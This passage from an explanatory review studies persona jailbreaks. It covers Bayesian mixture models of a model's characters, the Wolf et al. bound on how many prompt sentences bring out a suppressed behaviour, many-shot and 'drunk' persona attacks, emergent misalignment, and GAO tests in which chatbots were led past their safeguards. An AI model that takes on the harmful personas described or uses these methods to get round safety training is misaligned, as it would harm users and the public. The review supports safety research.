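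It is less clear how well formed these characters are. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict whether the character that emerges will be coherent or account for everything the model does. Some of the misbehaviour may also come from damage to the model's ability to represent different characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models fill in questionnaires while playing various characters. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the models chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when asked the same question again in the same role. In one large model, Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between characters had also shrunk to fewer dimensions. A model in this state has partly lost the ability to tell characters apart, which is different from adopting a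 harmful character with that ability intact. Both could be happening at once.

None of this evidence supports the strongest claim, that a hidden agent with its own aims lies behind the Assistant. Such an agent should have the same aims however it was brought out. But these models leaned towards control and surveillance after training on insecure code and towards harmful advice after training on bad advice, and Claude said it wanted paperclips when someone else had written the start of its sentence. These differences look like a model drawing on different characters, though they don't rule out a hidden agent that happens to agree with whichever character is speaking.

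The main weakness in applying this evidence to jailbreaks is that nearly all the causal findings come from people who could retrain the model or overwrite its activations. An ordinary user can influence the model only through the text of the conversation.

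## Why a prompt can bring back a suppressed character

A user can change a model's character through text alone because the model infers who is speaking from the text. Post-training makes the Assistant by far the most likely speaker in a chat, but a prompt can supply evidence for another character. Probability theory predicts how much evidence it takes to bring back a suppressed character, and researchers have checked some of these predictions on real models.

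### The prompt as evidence

Suppose a model is a weighted mixture of two characters, the Assistant and a harmful one. Each character's weight is the probability that it is the one speaking. The weights before the prompt are the prior, and Bayes' rule gives the weights after it:

odds after the prompt = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here compare the harmful character with the Assistant. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the prompt is if the harmful character is speaking than if the Assistant is. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999, and each sentence of the prompt is four times more likely under the harmful character. Five sentences multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, bringing them to 1,024 to 999, just over even. If training had cut the prior to one in a million, ten sentences would also bring the odds to just over even, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576.

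| Sentences in the prompt | Harmful character's weight, prior of 1 in 1,000 | Harmful character's weight, prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.006% |
| 5 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 94% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 94% |

The harmful character can appear suddenly as the prompt gets longer. With the higher prior, a tester who stopped after two sentences would see it 1.6% of the time and might call the model safe, but five more sentences would raise that to 94%. Making the character a thousand times rarer only means that the prompt needs five more sentences to bring it out, because each sentence multiplies the odds. If the prior is exactly zero, no prompt can bring the character back, because zero times any number is still zero. In this model, removing a character completely is therefore far more effective than making it very rare.

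An unpleasant prompt can be weak evidence for a villain. A historian's question about a massacre is about as likely in a conversation with the Assistant as in one with a villain, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and it barely changes the odds of the villain persona.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They assume that every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it would write next. They then split the model's distribution over texts, P, into an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

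P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Three numbers describe the split:

- α is the prior weight of the ill-behaved part, and must be above zero.
- β measures how easy the parts are to tell apart. In text written by P₋, each new sentence must favour P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, however much text came before it.
- γ is a negative number. The average score of P₋ must stay at or below γ after every possible prompt.

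If these conditions hold, then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

n = (1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The idea of the proof is to let the ill-behaved part write the prompt. By the definition of β, the log-likelihood ratio of an n-sentence text from P₋ is more than βn on average, so at least one such text must exceed βn. Given that text as a prompt, the model's odds of P₋ against P₊ become at least e^(βn) × α/(1 − α). These odds grow without limit as n grows, so the weight left on P₊, call it w, shrinks towards zero. Even if P₊ wrote nothing but perfect sentences, it could raise the average score by at most 2w above γ. Once w is below ε/2, the model has met the target. (This sketch needs only ln 2 in the formula, so the published bound is slightly generous.)

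In the earlier example, β is ln 4, or about 1.39. With a prior of one in a thousand, the term (1/β) × ln 1/α comes to five sentences, as before. Setting ε = 0.1 adds 2.7, so eight sentences are enough, or thirteen for a prior of one in a million. Doubling β halves the length. A short prompt can therefore still bring out a behaviour that training has made extremely rare, provided that text containing that behaviour is distinctive.

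Wolf and colleagues also calculated how much two common precautions would lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Generating N answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds (1/β) × ln N sentences, which is only five in the example even with a thousand answers per question. An opening instruction that tells the model to behave well adds sentences in proportion to its own length. Under a further condition on how much the evidence varies between texts, most long texts from P₋ will work as prompts, so the attacker doesn't need to find one particular string.

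### Whether real models fit the assumptions

Splitting the model in two assumes very little, since any distribution can be divided into a worse part and a better one. The theorem's conditions on the parts are much stronger. One is that P₋ must keep misbehaving after every prompt, whereas even a murderer in a novel can give someone directions to the station. A language model gives every possible sentence some probability above zero, but that only shows that it could produce a bad sentence by chance, and the theorem requires a component that keeps producing them.

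The persona features in GPT-4o and the open models are evidence that something like this component exists. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small group of directions, shared by four unrelated subjects, in a model before any fine-tuning on bad data. Adding these directions to the model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Blocking them throughout the harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. So the model already had a harmful disposition that could be revived, and α was probably not zero in any practical sense. But the experiment changed activations directly, so it doesn't show how much text, if any, would have the same effect.

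The condition on β is harder to check because nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable and treated it as P₋, with the original chat model as P₊. On text written by the disagreeable copy, the copy's log-probability exceeded the original's by about 20 per sentence, and this gap persisted as the text grew longer. In a second test, they gave the original model longer and longer passages by the disagreeable copy. The original became more and more like the copy and began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, as they had estimated from their fitted curve. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

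The second test is decent evidence that a short text can make a polite chat model disagreeable. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the same chat model represented the well-behaved part in the first test and the whole mixture in the second. The gap between it and the disagreeable copy stayed wide in the first test but closed in the second. Disagreeableness is also a mild vice, and a prompt may bring it out more easily than it could get a model to help with a serious crime.

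The theorem treats a prompt as a single stretch of text, but a chat has two speakers, and a hostile sentence in the user's turn is mainly evidence about the user. Post-training shows the model many rude or malicious users whom the Assistant answers politely, so the model may learn that such sentences are weak evidence about who is replying. In the formula, that would make β small and the required prompt long. A persona jailbreak gets round this by directly addressing who is replying. Developers therefore have more room than the theorem's title suggests, since they can reduce both the harmful persona's prior and how strongly a hostile prompt counts as evidence for it.

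### When the Assistant answers back

In a conversation, the Assistant's replies become part of the text, and each refusal is evidence for the Assistant. Suppose each refusal is one sentence long and four times more likely under the Assistant than under the harmful character, which is enough to cancel one hostile sentence from the user. A user who writes one hostile sentence per turn then makes no lasting progress. A user who writes two per turn reaches even odds between the two characters on the fourth turn, after eight hostile sentences. Five would have been enough in a single message, but here three more are needed to offset the three refusals in between.

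Wolf and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under slightly stronger conditions, a user can still bring out the suppressed character in conversation, but must write more in total, and the additional amount grows with how much the model has written. They estimated that each sentence from the Assistant required one and a half to three more sentences from the user. These are upper bounds, and a well-chosen prompt could be shorter.

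Once the Assistant gives a harmful reply, that reply is strong evidence that the speaker is the harmful character. It may be stronger evidence than anything the user could write, because it shows directly how this speaker answers. The reply also stays in the conversation, which makes another harmful reply more likely.

### Measuring how models weigh the evidence

Researchers can test the mixture account's predictions by putting a known number of examples in a prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that uses this method, with dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly. The prompt doesn't need to describe a character. If the model treats each exchange as evidence, its behaviour should follow the S-shaped curve in the table.

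Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with personality questionnaires. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 questions with the answers a particular character would give, then asked whether it would say a new statement. The five characters were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist and two kinds of nihilist. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer that fitted the character rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from each character. In their equation, steering adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the prior odds, so it should move the curve sideways without changing its shape. They fitted the equation at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The predictions had a correlation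 of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

Steering a model along a harmful internal direction and giving it examples in a prompt both change the odds that it acts as a villain. A model already steered slightly towards a villain should therefore need fewer examples to become one. The evidence is limited because the models were small, and agreeing with a psychopath's statement in a questionnaire is very different from helping with a crime.

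Contrary to the simple arithmetic, each new example in the experiment counted for less than the one before, so the evidence from N examples grew more slowly than N. If, for illustration, it grew with the square root of N, five units of evidence would take 25 examples and ten units would take 100. Cutting the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the evidence needed, so it would quadruple the length of the prompt instead of doubling it. Suppressing a character may therefore give more protection than the theorem implies, although a model that can read a whole book at once has room for a great many examples.

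In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether post-training lowers the prior of a behaviour or damages the model's knowledge of the behaviour itself. They derived an equation with separate terms for the two and first tested it on small networks that they had trained on artificial text from five equally common sources. The equation correctly recovered roughly equal priors. Given only the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest better than three rival equations did, though it was no better than they were at fitting whole curves.

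When the researchers fine-tuned these networks on one source alone, the prior eventually jumped to that source, and larger networks needed more fine-tuning before it did. They then compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on many-shot jailbreaks. Post-training had lowered the prior of the harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn it from examples in the prompt. In the mixture account, a dormant character is therefore improbable but intact. The result comes from fitting an equation to the model's answers, so it doesn't identify anything inside the model that corresponds to the prior.

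### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

The experiments so far tested whether a model would copy the behaviour in its prompt. Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that narrow harmful examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, making the model broadly misaligned as fine-tuning does, but without changing its weights. The mixture account predicts this. If bad advice about one subject is evidence of a malicious adviser, the model should update on it whether the advice appears in training or in the conversation.

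Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. They fine-tuned open models on insecure code or bad advice, in twelve combinations of model and subject, and asked them 822 varied questions. They also measured how far each question was from the training examples in the original model's activations. The farther away a question was, the less evil the answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When they used a prompt instead of fine-tuning to make the models evil, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning spreads harm to similar questions and doesn't switch the model to an evil character.

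A persona could still explain this contrast. After fine-tuning, a question that resembles the training examples could be evidence that the bad adviser will answer, while other questions would still get the Assistant. A prompt that says the speaker is evil applies equally to every question. On this reading, both results come from a mixture of personas, but the evidence for the harmful one is in the question in the first case and in the prompt in the second. Repeating the measurement on models that have seen the narrow examples only in a prompt would help decide between the two accounts. If the harm also faded as questions became less like the examples, the examples would be working like fine-tuning rather than like a declared persona.

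The study adds to the evidence against a single harmful character. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the medical one was nearly unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it worse. The P₋ of the theorem is probably many characters, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

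### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023) argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that training that suppresses harmful characters also makes them easier to bring out. Waluigi is the scheming counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo calls the character that developers want "Luigi" and its opposite "Waluigi". In the essay's example, developers instruct a chatbot to hate croissants. Nardo expects the chatbot to be partly a sincere croissant-hater and partly a croissant-lover pretending to hate them, and gives three arguments for this.

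One explanation is that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants, for example, has probably had trouble with people discussing them. A model that has learned this pattern may respond to a strict rule by predicting that somebody will break it.

Another argument concerns how much information it takes to specify a character. A character who is polite, honest and opposed to racism takes a lot, because the model has to represent what politeness, honesty and racism are. Once it does, specifying a character with the opposite traits takes almost no additional information. Training that specifies the good character therefore also supplies most of the information needed to specify the bad one.

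The last argument is that a model trained on a large amount of fiction can predict what a villain will be like from the hero, as a human reader can. Stories usually pair a hero with an enemy who has the opposite traits, as *101 Dalmatians* pairs its kind dog-lovers with Cruella de Vil.

All three accounts plausibly explain why the opposite character would be readily available to the model, but they don't show that the model becomes more likely to speak as that character. A character with a short description can still be improbable, and the training that specifies the good character can also teach the model that the reversed version never speaks. Many characters also lack a clear opposite. The opposite of a preacher might be an atheist, a Satanist or a hypocrite.

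Later experiments mostly go against the claim that training raises the prior of the opposite character. Arora and colleagues found that post-training lowered it in Llama. Nardo's argument also suggests that a model already trained to be an Assistant should turn harmful more easily when fine-tuned on bad examples. But in Betley's experiments the base model turned harmful more easily than the post-trained one, and in Wang's experiments with GPT-4o safety training made little difference.

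A weaker version of the claim has some support. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in a base model. If that is right, post-training makes the harmful character rarer but also makes each sentence in its voice much stronger evidence for that character. In the running example, cutting the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of sentences needed from five to ten. If training also made β five times larger, only two would be needed, and the model that looks safer would be easier to jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. It rests on two behaviours and on stand-ins for the real components, and it fits poorly with the finding in Llama 3.1 that post-training changed the prior but not how well the model learned from harmful examples.

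### Does every conversation end in collapse?

Nardo also conjectured that a long enough conversation will collapse into the waluigi and stay there. The argument is that a secret villain can be polite for as long as it likes, so only a vicious reply is conclusive, permanently ruling out a sincerely good character because such a character would never turn vicious. The essay's main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in the published conversations and didn't turn friendly again. People were more likely to publish those conversations than dull ones, so they are weak evidence of how often a hostile chatbot recovers.

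Readers soon found a mistake in the argument. Each polite reply is evidence against the Waluigi, and this evidence accumulates. One reader gave the example of a Luigi who always says "A" and a Waluigi who says "A" or "B" with equal probability, with both characters equally likely at the start. Luigi is twice as likely to say "A", so each "A" doubles the odds that the character is Luigi. After ten of them, the odds are 1,024 to 1. The chance of ever seeing a "B" never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts, because there is a 50% chance that the character was Luigi from the start.

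Another reader tried to defend the conjecture by pointing out that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If only the last ten replies fit, older evidence drops out and Waluigi's weight can never fall below 1 in 1,025. There is then always a small chance of a "B", and if Waluigi says only "B" once he has revealed himself, the conversation must eventually get stuck there. This is correct, but each additional reply that fits halves the minimum weight, and at a hundred replies it is too small to matter in any real conversation.

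Nardo accepted that the mathematical objection was probably right, and later conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable", since a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever. Nardo also suggested that training would leave only waluigis that behave perfectly until they meet a particular trigger. But such a character would be exactly as polite as Luigi before the trigger, so polite replies wouldn't change the odds of the model playing one or the other. The waluigi would appear only when someone supplied the trigger, which would be a jailbreak rather than a collapse over time.

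The essay also argues that reinforcement learning favours deceptive waluigis because they earn good scores by pretending. One reader replied that the same reasoning applies to any character that behaves well during training, including one that would later start ranting about toaster ovens. Training would strengthen the deceiver in particular only if it rewarded something that the deceiver does and the sincere character doesn't, and the essay doesn't identify any such behaviour.

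### A formula for when chatbots turn bad

In October 2026, newspapers reported that physicists at George Washington University had published a simple formula in the journal *Patterns* that predicts when a chatbot will turn bad (e.g. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026)). The formula doesn't mention characters, but it too describes a competition between good and bad continuations whose outcome depends on the conversation so far.

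Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, start with six acceptable phrases on a topic and six unacceptable ones. They average the activations for each set to get two points, B for the good phrases and D for the bad ones, and average the activations for the conversation to get a third point, C. The score x = C · (D − B) then measures whether the conversation lies closer to the bad phrases, much like the cruelty score worked out earlier. If x is positive, the model should produce bad text at once. If x is negative, it should start well, and may turn bad later if the good text itself leans towards D. The number of good sentences before that happens is

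n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × e^(B · (C − B))

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), an earlier version of the work, gives a small example with two-number activations. The question is at (0.4, −0.3), B at (0.8, 0) and D at (0.9, 0.5). For the question alone, x is 0.21 − 0.32 = −0.11, so the answer starts well. But B · D is 0.72 and B · B is 0.64, so good text moves the model towards D. The formula gives (−0.11 / −0.08) × e^(−0.32), or about 1.0, so the answer should turn bad after one good sentence.

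The test asked seven models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether bad text would come at once or later in 19 of 21 cases. In the earlier version, which used six of the models, it was right in 16 of 18 cases, but guessing "at once" every time would have been right in 13. The method also confuses "the Earth is flat" with "the Earth is not flat", because the two sentences have similar activations. All seven were base models such as GPT-2, which have no trained Assistant character, so the result is almost no evidence about suppressed characters.

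Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. This analysis bears more directly on the mixture account. The share of harmful content earlier in a conversation best predicted a harmful reply (odds ratio 4.7). A harmful user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length made no detectable difference. Johnson and Huo say that no competing account predicts this pattern, but a mixture of characters does, at least roughly, because good replies offset bad ones and the balance between them matters most. A more ordinary explanation is that some conversations are about harmful subjects from beginning to end. The analysis used message labels rather than activations, so it can't test the formula's geometry either.

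The same data are a problem for the collapse conjecture, because the chatbots usually went back to harmless replies after giving harmful ones. If a chatbot stayed harmful once it became harmful, its harmful replies would continue unbroken to the end of the conversation, and each reply would strongly predict the next. The correlation between consecutive replies was 0.09, which is above chance, so harmful replies do cluster, but only weakly.

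## What persona jailbreaks ask for and how often they succeed

A persona jailbreak tells the model who to be, which is the most explicit way to give it evidence about who is speaking. Researchers have measured how often these prompts work on several open models and some older commercial ones, but there is much less public evidence about the strongest models.

### Four things a prompt can try to change

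Some persona jailbreaks give the model a new identity, with its own name, history or job. The model learned to refuse as the Assistant, so it may be less likely to predict a refusal when writing another character's lines. Asking for a different identity can be harmless, as when businesses rename their chatbots or people practise job interviews with them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that open models given roles such as lawyer and debugger typically took them on while still describing themselves as AI. This kind of jailbreak needs the new identity to replace the Assistant, which is a bigger change than giving the Assistant a job.

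Other jailbreaks change the character's stated values, for example by saying that it is a propagandist or supports political violence. This is the most direct way to request a harmful persona. It should also be the easiest to recognise, because the prompt has to describe the harmful character, and a safety-trained model has probably been trained on many such descriptions followed by a refusal.

In a fictional frame, the model remains the author and the villain is a character in its story. Novelists need villains, so an assistant that refused to write them would be much less useful. The user hopes the model will judge everything in the story by the standards of fiction. That makes sense for a cruel speech, but a working poison recipe is just as dangerous when a chemist in a novel recites it. It is also hard to tell whether a successful prompt like this changed the model's persona, since an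 obliging Assistant could have written the same story.

The last kind of jailbreak uses a claim that the model's usual restrictions have been lifted, or that they don't apply to this user or this version of the model. The speaker can still be the Assistant, which may comply without malice because it is mistaken about what it is allowed to do.

Real prompts often mix these. DAN combined a new name with a claim about the rules, and other users made "evil" versions that added bad values. Most of the rates below come from prompts that change identity, values or both, so they don't show which of the four works best.

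### The rates in open models

Studies usually measure success by the harmful response rate, the share of answers that a judge marks as harmful. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) measured a rate of 42.48% for GPT-4 with personas and 0.23% without them. The personas were particularly effective at eliciting xenophobia, sexism and disinformation.

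Lu and colleagues used the prompts from that work to test three newer open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They sampled 1,100 pairs, each with a persona and a question, covering 44 kinds of harm. With the persona, 65.3% to 88.5% of responses were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone.

Going from 4.5% to 65.3% multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about 40, and going from 0.5% to 88.5% multiplies them by about 1,500. In the earlier example, each hostile sentence multiplied the odds by four, so it would take roughly three to five such sentences to produce increases this large. The comparison is loose, because a harmful character sometimes gives a harmless answer and the Assistant sometimes gives a harmful one. But it suggests that a short description of a character can provide as much evidence as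 the mixture account requires.

Lu and colleagues put the persona in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Models learn in post-training to follow these instructions closely, so a persona there may work better than the same text in a user's message. Most people who use a commercial chatbot through its website can't write its system prompt, but anyone who downloads an open model can, so the rates describe a realistic attack on these three models.

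### How the judge was checked

Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. Lu and colleagues compared its verdicts with a person's on 200 samples and found 91.6% agreement. How good this is depends on how many of the sampled answers were harmful. If three quarters were, a judge that marked everything as harmful would still agree with the person 75% of the time.

Even so, the judge's mistakes are very unlikely to explain the result. Suppose the person was right in every disagreement and the judge always erred by marking a harmless answer as harmful. If the sample was typical of the answers given with a persona, the lowest of the three rates would fall from 65.3% to about 57%, which is still more than twelve times the highest rate without a persona.

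### What counted as harmful

A bigger problem is that the judge's label covered very different answers. Lu and colleagues print two examples from Llama 3.3 70B. In one, the model played an environmental extremist and recommended vandalism, disrupted supply chains and cyber attacks against polluting businesses. In the other, it played an author who wanted women to be subordinate to men, and proposed laws giving husbands authority over their wives. The first answer encourages crime, while the second is a misogynist opinion. The question set also includes one about running a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

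Expressing an extremist opinion is enough to do harm, and a model needs no special knowledge to write one. Practical help with a crime is dangerous only if it is correct and detailed enough to use. Even the passage about sabotage names kinds of attack without explaining how to carry them out. A model playing a villain may sound threatening but provide little that a real criminal could use. The chance that a criminal would get working instructions could therefore be much lower than 88.5%. Separate rates for opinions and practical help would be more informative, and the 2023 results suggest that opinions would be easier to obtain.

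Some of the questions also have innocent answers. An Assistant asked how to disrupt polluting businesses can suggest a boycott, so the low rates without a persona don't show that the models were refusing. In such cases the persona may have changed how the model interpreted the question, rather than overcome a refusal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a description can change a model's character, but weaker evidence that the description can get a model to help with a plainly criminal request, which is what people usually mean by a jailbreak.

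The choice of character also matters. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model one of 275 roles, had it answer an unrelated question in that role, and then asked a harmful question. The model gave harmful answers more often as a demon than as an angel. Characters that aren't wicked can also weaken a model's safety.

### Drunken text

Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere made language models act drunk (*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, January 2026). Mackey-Laws announced the research for the University of New South Wales that September (*Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*).

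The researchers collected 63,577 messages that read as if drunk people had written them, mostly from a Reddit forum and the rest from a website where people post texts from the night before. Two human annotators rated 75% of the messages as relevant. The researchers then used three methods: prompting models to act drunk, fine-tuning models on the messages, and reinforcement learning with a reward for text that sounded drunk.

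They tested the results on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Many openly ask for help with wrongdoing, such as writing a phishing email or forging documents, so success here is closer to the usual meaning of a jailbreak than in Lu's experiment. An AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, marked the answers. The table shows how many requests succeeded with two of the methods and with a well-known prompt that describes an amoral, scheming character. A dash means the researchers give no figure.

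| Model | Well-known amoral persona | Drunk persona in a prompt | Fine-tuning on drunken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 21% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 45% | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 31% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 76% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | – | 90% | 74% |

The amoral character never succeeded, although it was much closer to a villain than the drunk was. Shetty and colleagues think that current safety training has largely dealt with such handwritten prompts. On the mixture account, a model that has often seen a famous jailbreak followed by a refusal may learn to treat that text as evidence for the Assistant. If so, the 0% success rate shows that the models had learned to recognise a particular prompt, and it is weak evidence about personas they hadn't seen.

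Fine-tuning did more damage than prompting in GPT-4 and Llama 2, but less in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. GPT-3.5 has no figure for fine-tuning because OpenAI's safety checks blocked the attempt. The same checks evidently allowed the GPT-4 version, perhaps because most of the messages don't look dangerous.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new text is harmless, so the researchers needed to show that drunkenness mattered. They trained other models on everyday dialogue with added typing errors, and these models differed greatly from the drunk ones. They also tested whether abusive messages were responsible. An automatic detector marked about 11,000 of the 57,000 training messages as toxic, but removing them made the attack, if anything, slightly more effective.

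Shetty and colleagues ran similar controls on the prompt. One asked the model to be sober but uninhibited, and another asked for ordinary answers with spelling mistakes. Neither generally worked as well as the drunk persona. They conclude that the effect comes from messy language and lowered inhibitions together. Another possibility is that the model takes on a whole type of writer, including traits the researchers didn't try to separate, such as loneliness or recklessness. This would resemble how GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on bad advice about cars.

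The drunk models also got worse at keeping secrets. In one scenario, the researchers asked whether a woman could tell a colleague about a co-worker's falsified results to get a bonus. The original model answered no, but all three drunk versions answered yes, one giving the reason that businesses are about making money.

The drunk may not be a harmful persona, since it has no wish to hurt anyone. It may be more like the model that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing, which helped with harmful requests without becoming hostile. If so, a persona jailbreak can succeed by weakening the Assistant's inhibitions, without activating a harmful persona. We can't tell from this study, because it measured only the models' answers. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and each test had 100 requests, so GPT-4's 21% is 21 answers.

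### How current commercial models fare

The rates above shouldn't be applied to the strongest models of late 2026. The open models are smaller and older, and Lu and colleagues tested them without the external filters and account monitoring that commercial chatbots have. There doesn't seem to be a public harmful response rate for persona jailbreaks on any current flagship model, and the public evidence is mostly about jailbreaks in general.

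OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 report on how the company tested the model, describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. OpenAI bases this on its own tests and on jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company. On its tests of jailbreaks for cyber attacks, it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These figures aren't specific to personas. If only a few of the tests used role play, Astra could be much better or worse than average at resisting it without much effect on the total.

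Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model's cyber safeguards by the kind of exchange they should block. Anthropic says they cover the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's safeguards, except that the newer model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A request for help breaking into a computer is risky whatever character the model is playing, so safeguards of this kind might stop many persona jailbreaks without being aimed at them. They would do little to stop a persona from giving bigoted opinions.

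In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that investigators asked two of the products for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused at first, but in under 12 hours each gave information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews, which tests practical harm much more strictly than having an AI judge rate a single answer.

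GAO says only that it got past the safeguards with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". It declined to give details to avoid helping attackers, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Role play is a common technique and could have been one of them, but it isn't clear from the public account whether the investigators asked any model to take on a persona.

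The investigation did use personas in another sense. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. This deceives the model about the user without changing the model's own character. The model can be fooled while remaining entirely the Assistant, because it treats the user as harmless.

Brinsa also reports that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a research organisation and academic studies. These failed on all four products. The investigators succeeded only after they improvised follow-up questions based on each chatbot's answers. Like the failure of the famous amoral persona, this suggests that current models resist published prompts much better than a person who adapts. A test that uses only a fixed list of old persona prompts would probably make these products look safer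 than they are.

The results don't give a success rate either. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the test once with each product, and that all four companies told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards. Raw Story reports that the companies also objected that GAO hadn't checked whether a search engine would have supplied the same material. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. The companies' objection is about how much the chatbots added, and it doesn't explain why the safeguards failed.

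OpenAI's reply to GAO shows why a low rate of harmful responses can be misleading. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT answers from the test and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. GAO still judged that the conversation had produced a viable plan. An attacker can assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable, or may need only a few bad ones. Lu's experiment scored single answers, so it can't detect this kind of failure, which may matter more in commercial products than a harmful persona that appears in the first reply.

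In May and June 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy put the same request to four chatbots for its *Online Harms AI Audit* and got very different responses. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, and ChatGPT fell in between. Across longer conversations about the harms covered by Canada's online safety law, roughly one attack in three ended with a chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. That figure covers all the attacks, so it isn't a success rate for persona jailbreaks. Because the chatbots responded so differently to a single request, even a good average for persona jailbreaks would be a poor guide to any one product.

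## What changes inside the model when its character shifts

A harmful answer to a persona prompt can come from a new character or from the usual Assistant agreeing to help, and the harmful response rate includes both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need a measure of the model's character that doesn't depend on judging the answer. Lu and colleagues built one from the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which they also tested with persona jailbreaks.

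### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues used Claude to help create 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. They prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The models answered every question in each role under all five of its prompts, for 1,200 answers per role. They also gave 1,200 answers as themselves, with either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself".

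Models sometimes refuse a role, or play it while still calling themselves an AI, so Lu and colleagues used another AI model to sort the answers by degree of role-play. They kept full and partial performances separate and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers. A model could therefore have separate entries for playing a robot fully and for remaining an AI with some robotic traits.

For each entry, they averaged the middle layer's activations over every token of the answers. The activations from a single answer largely reflect its subject and wording, but all the roles answered the same questions, so the differences between their averages are mostly due to the character. Each entry's average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each model's map had between 377 and 463 points.

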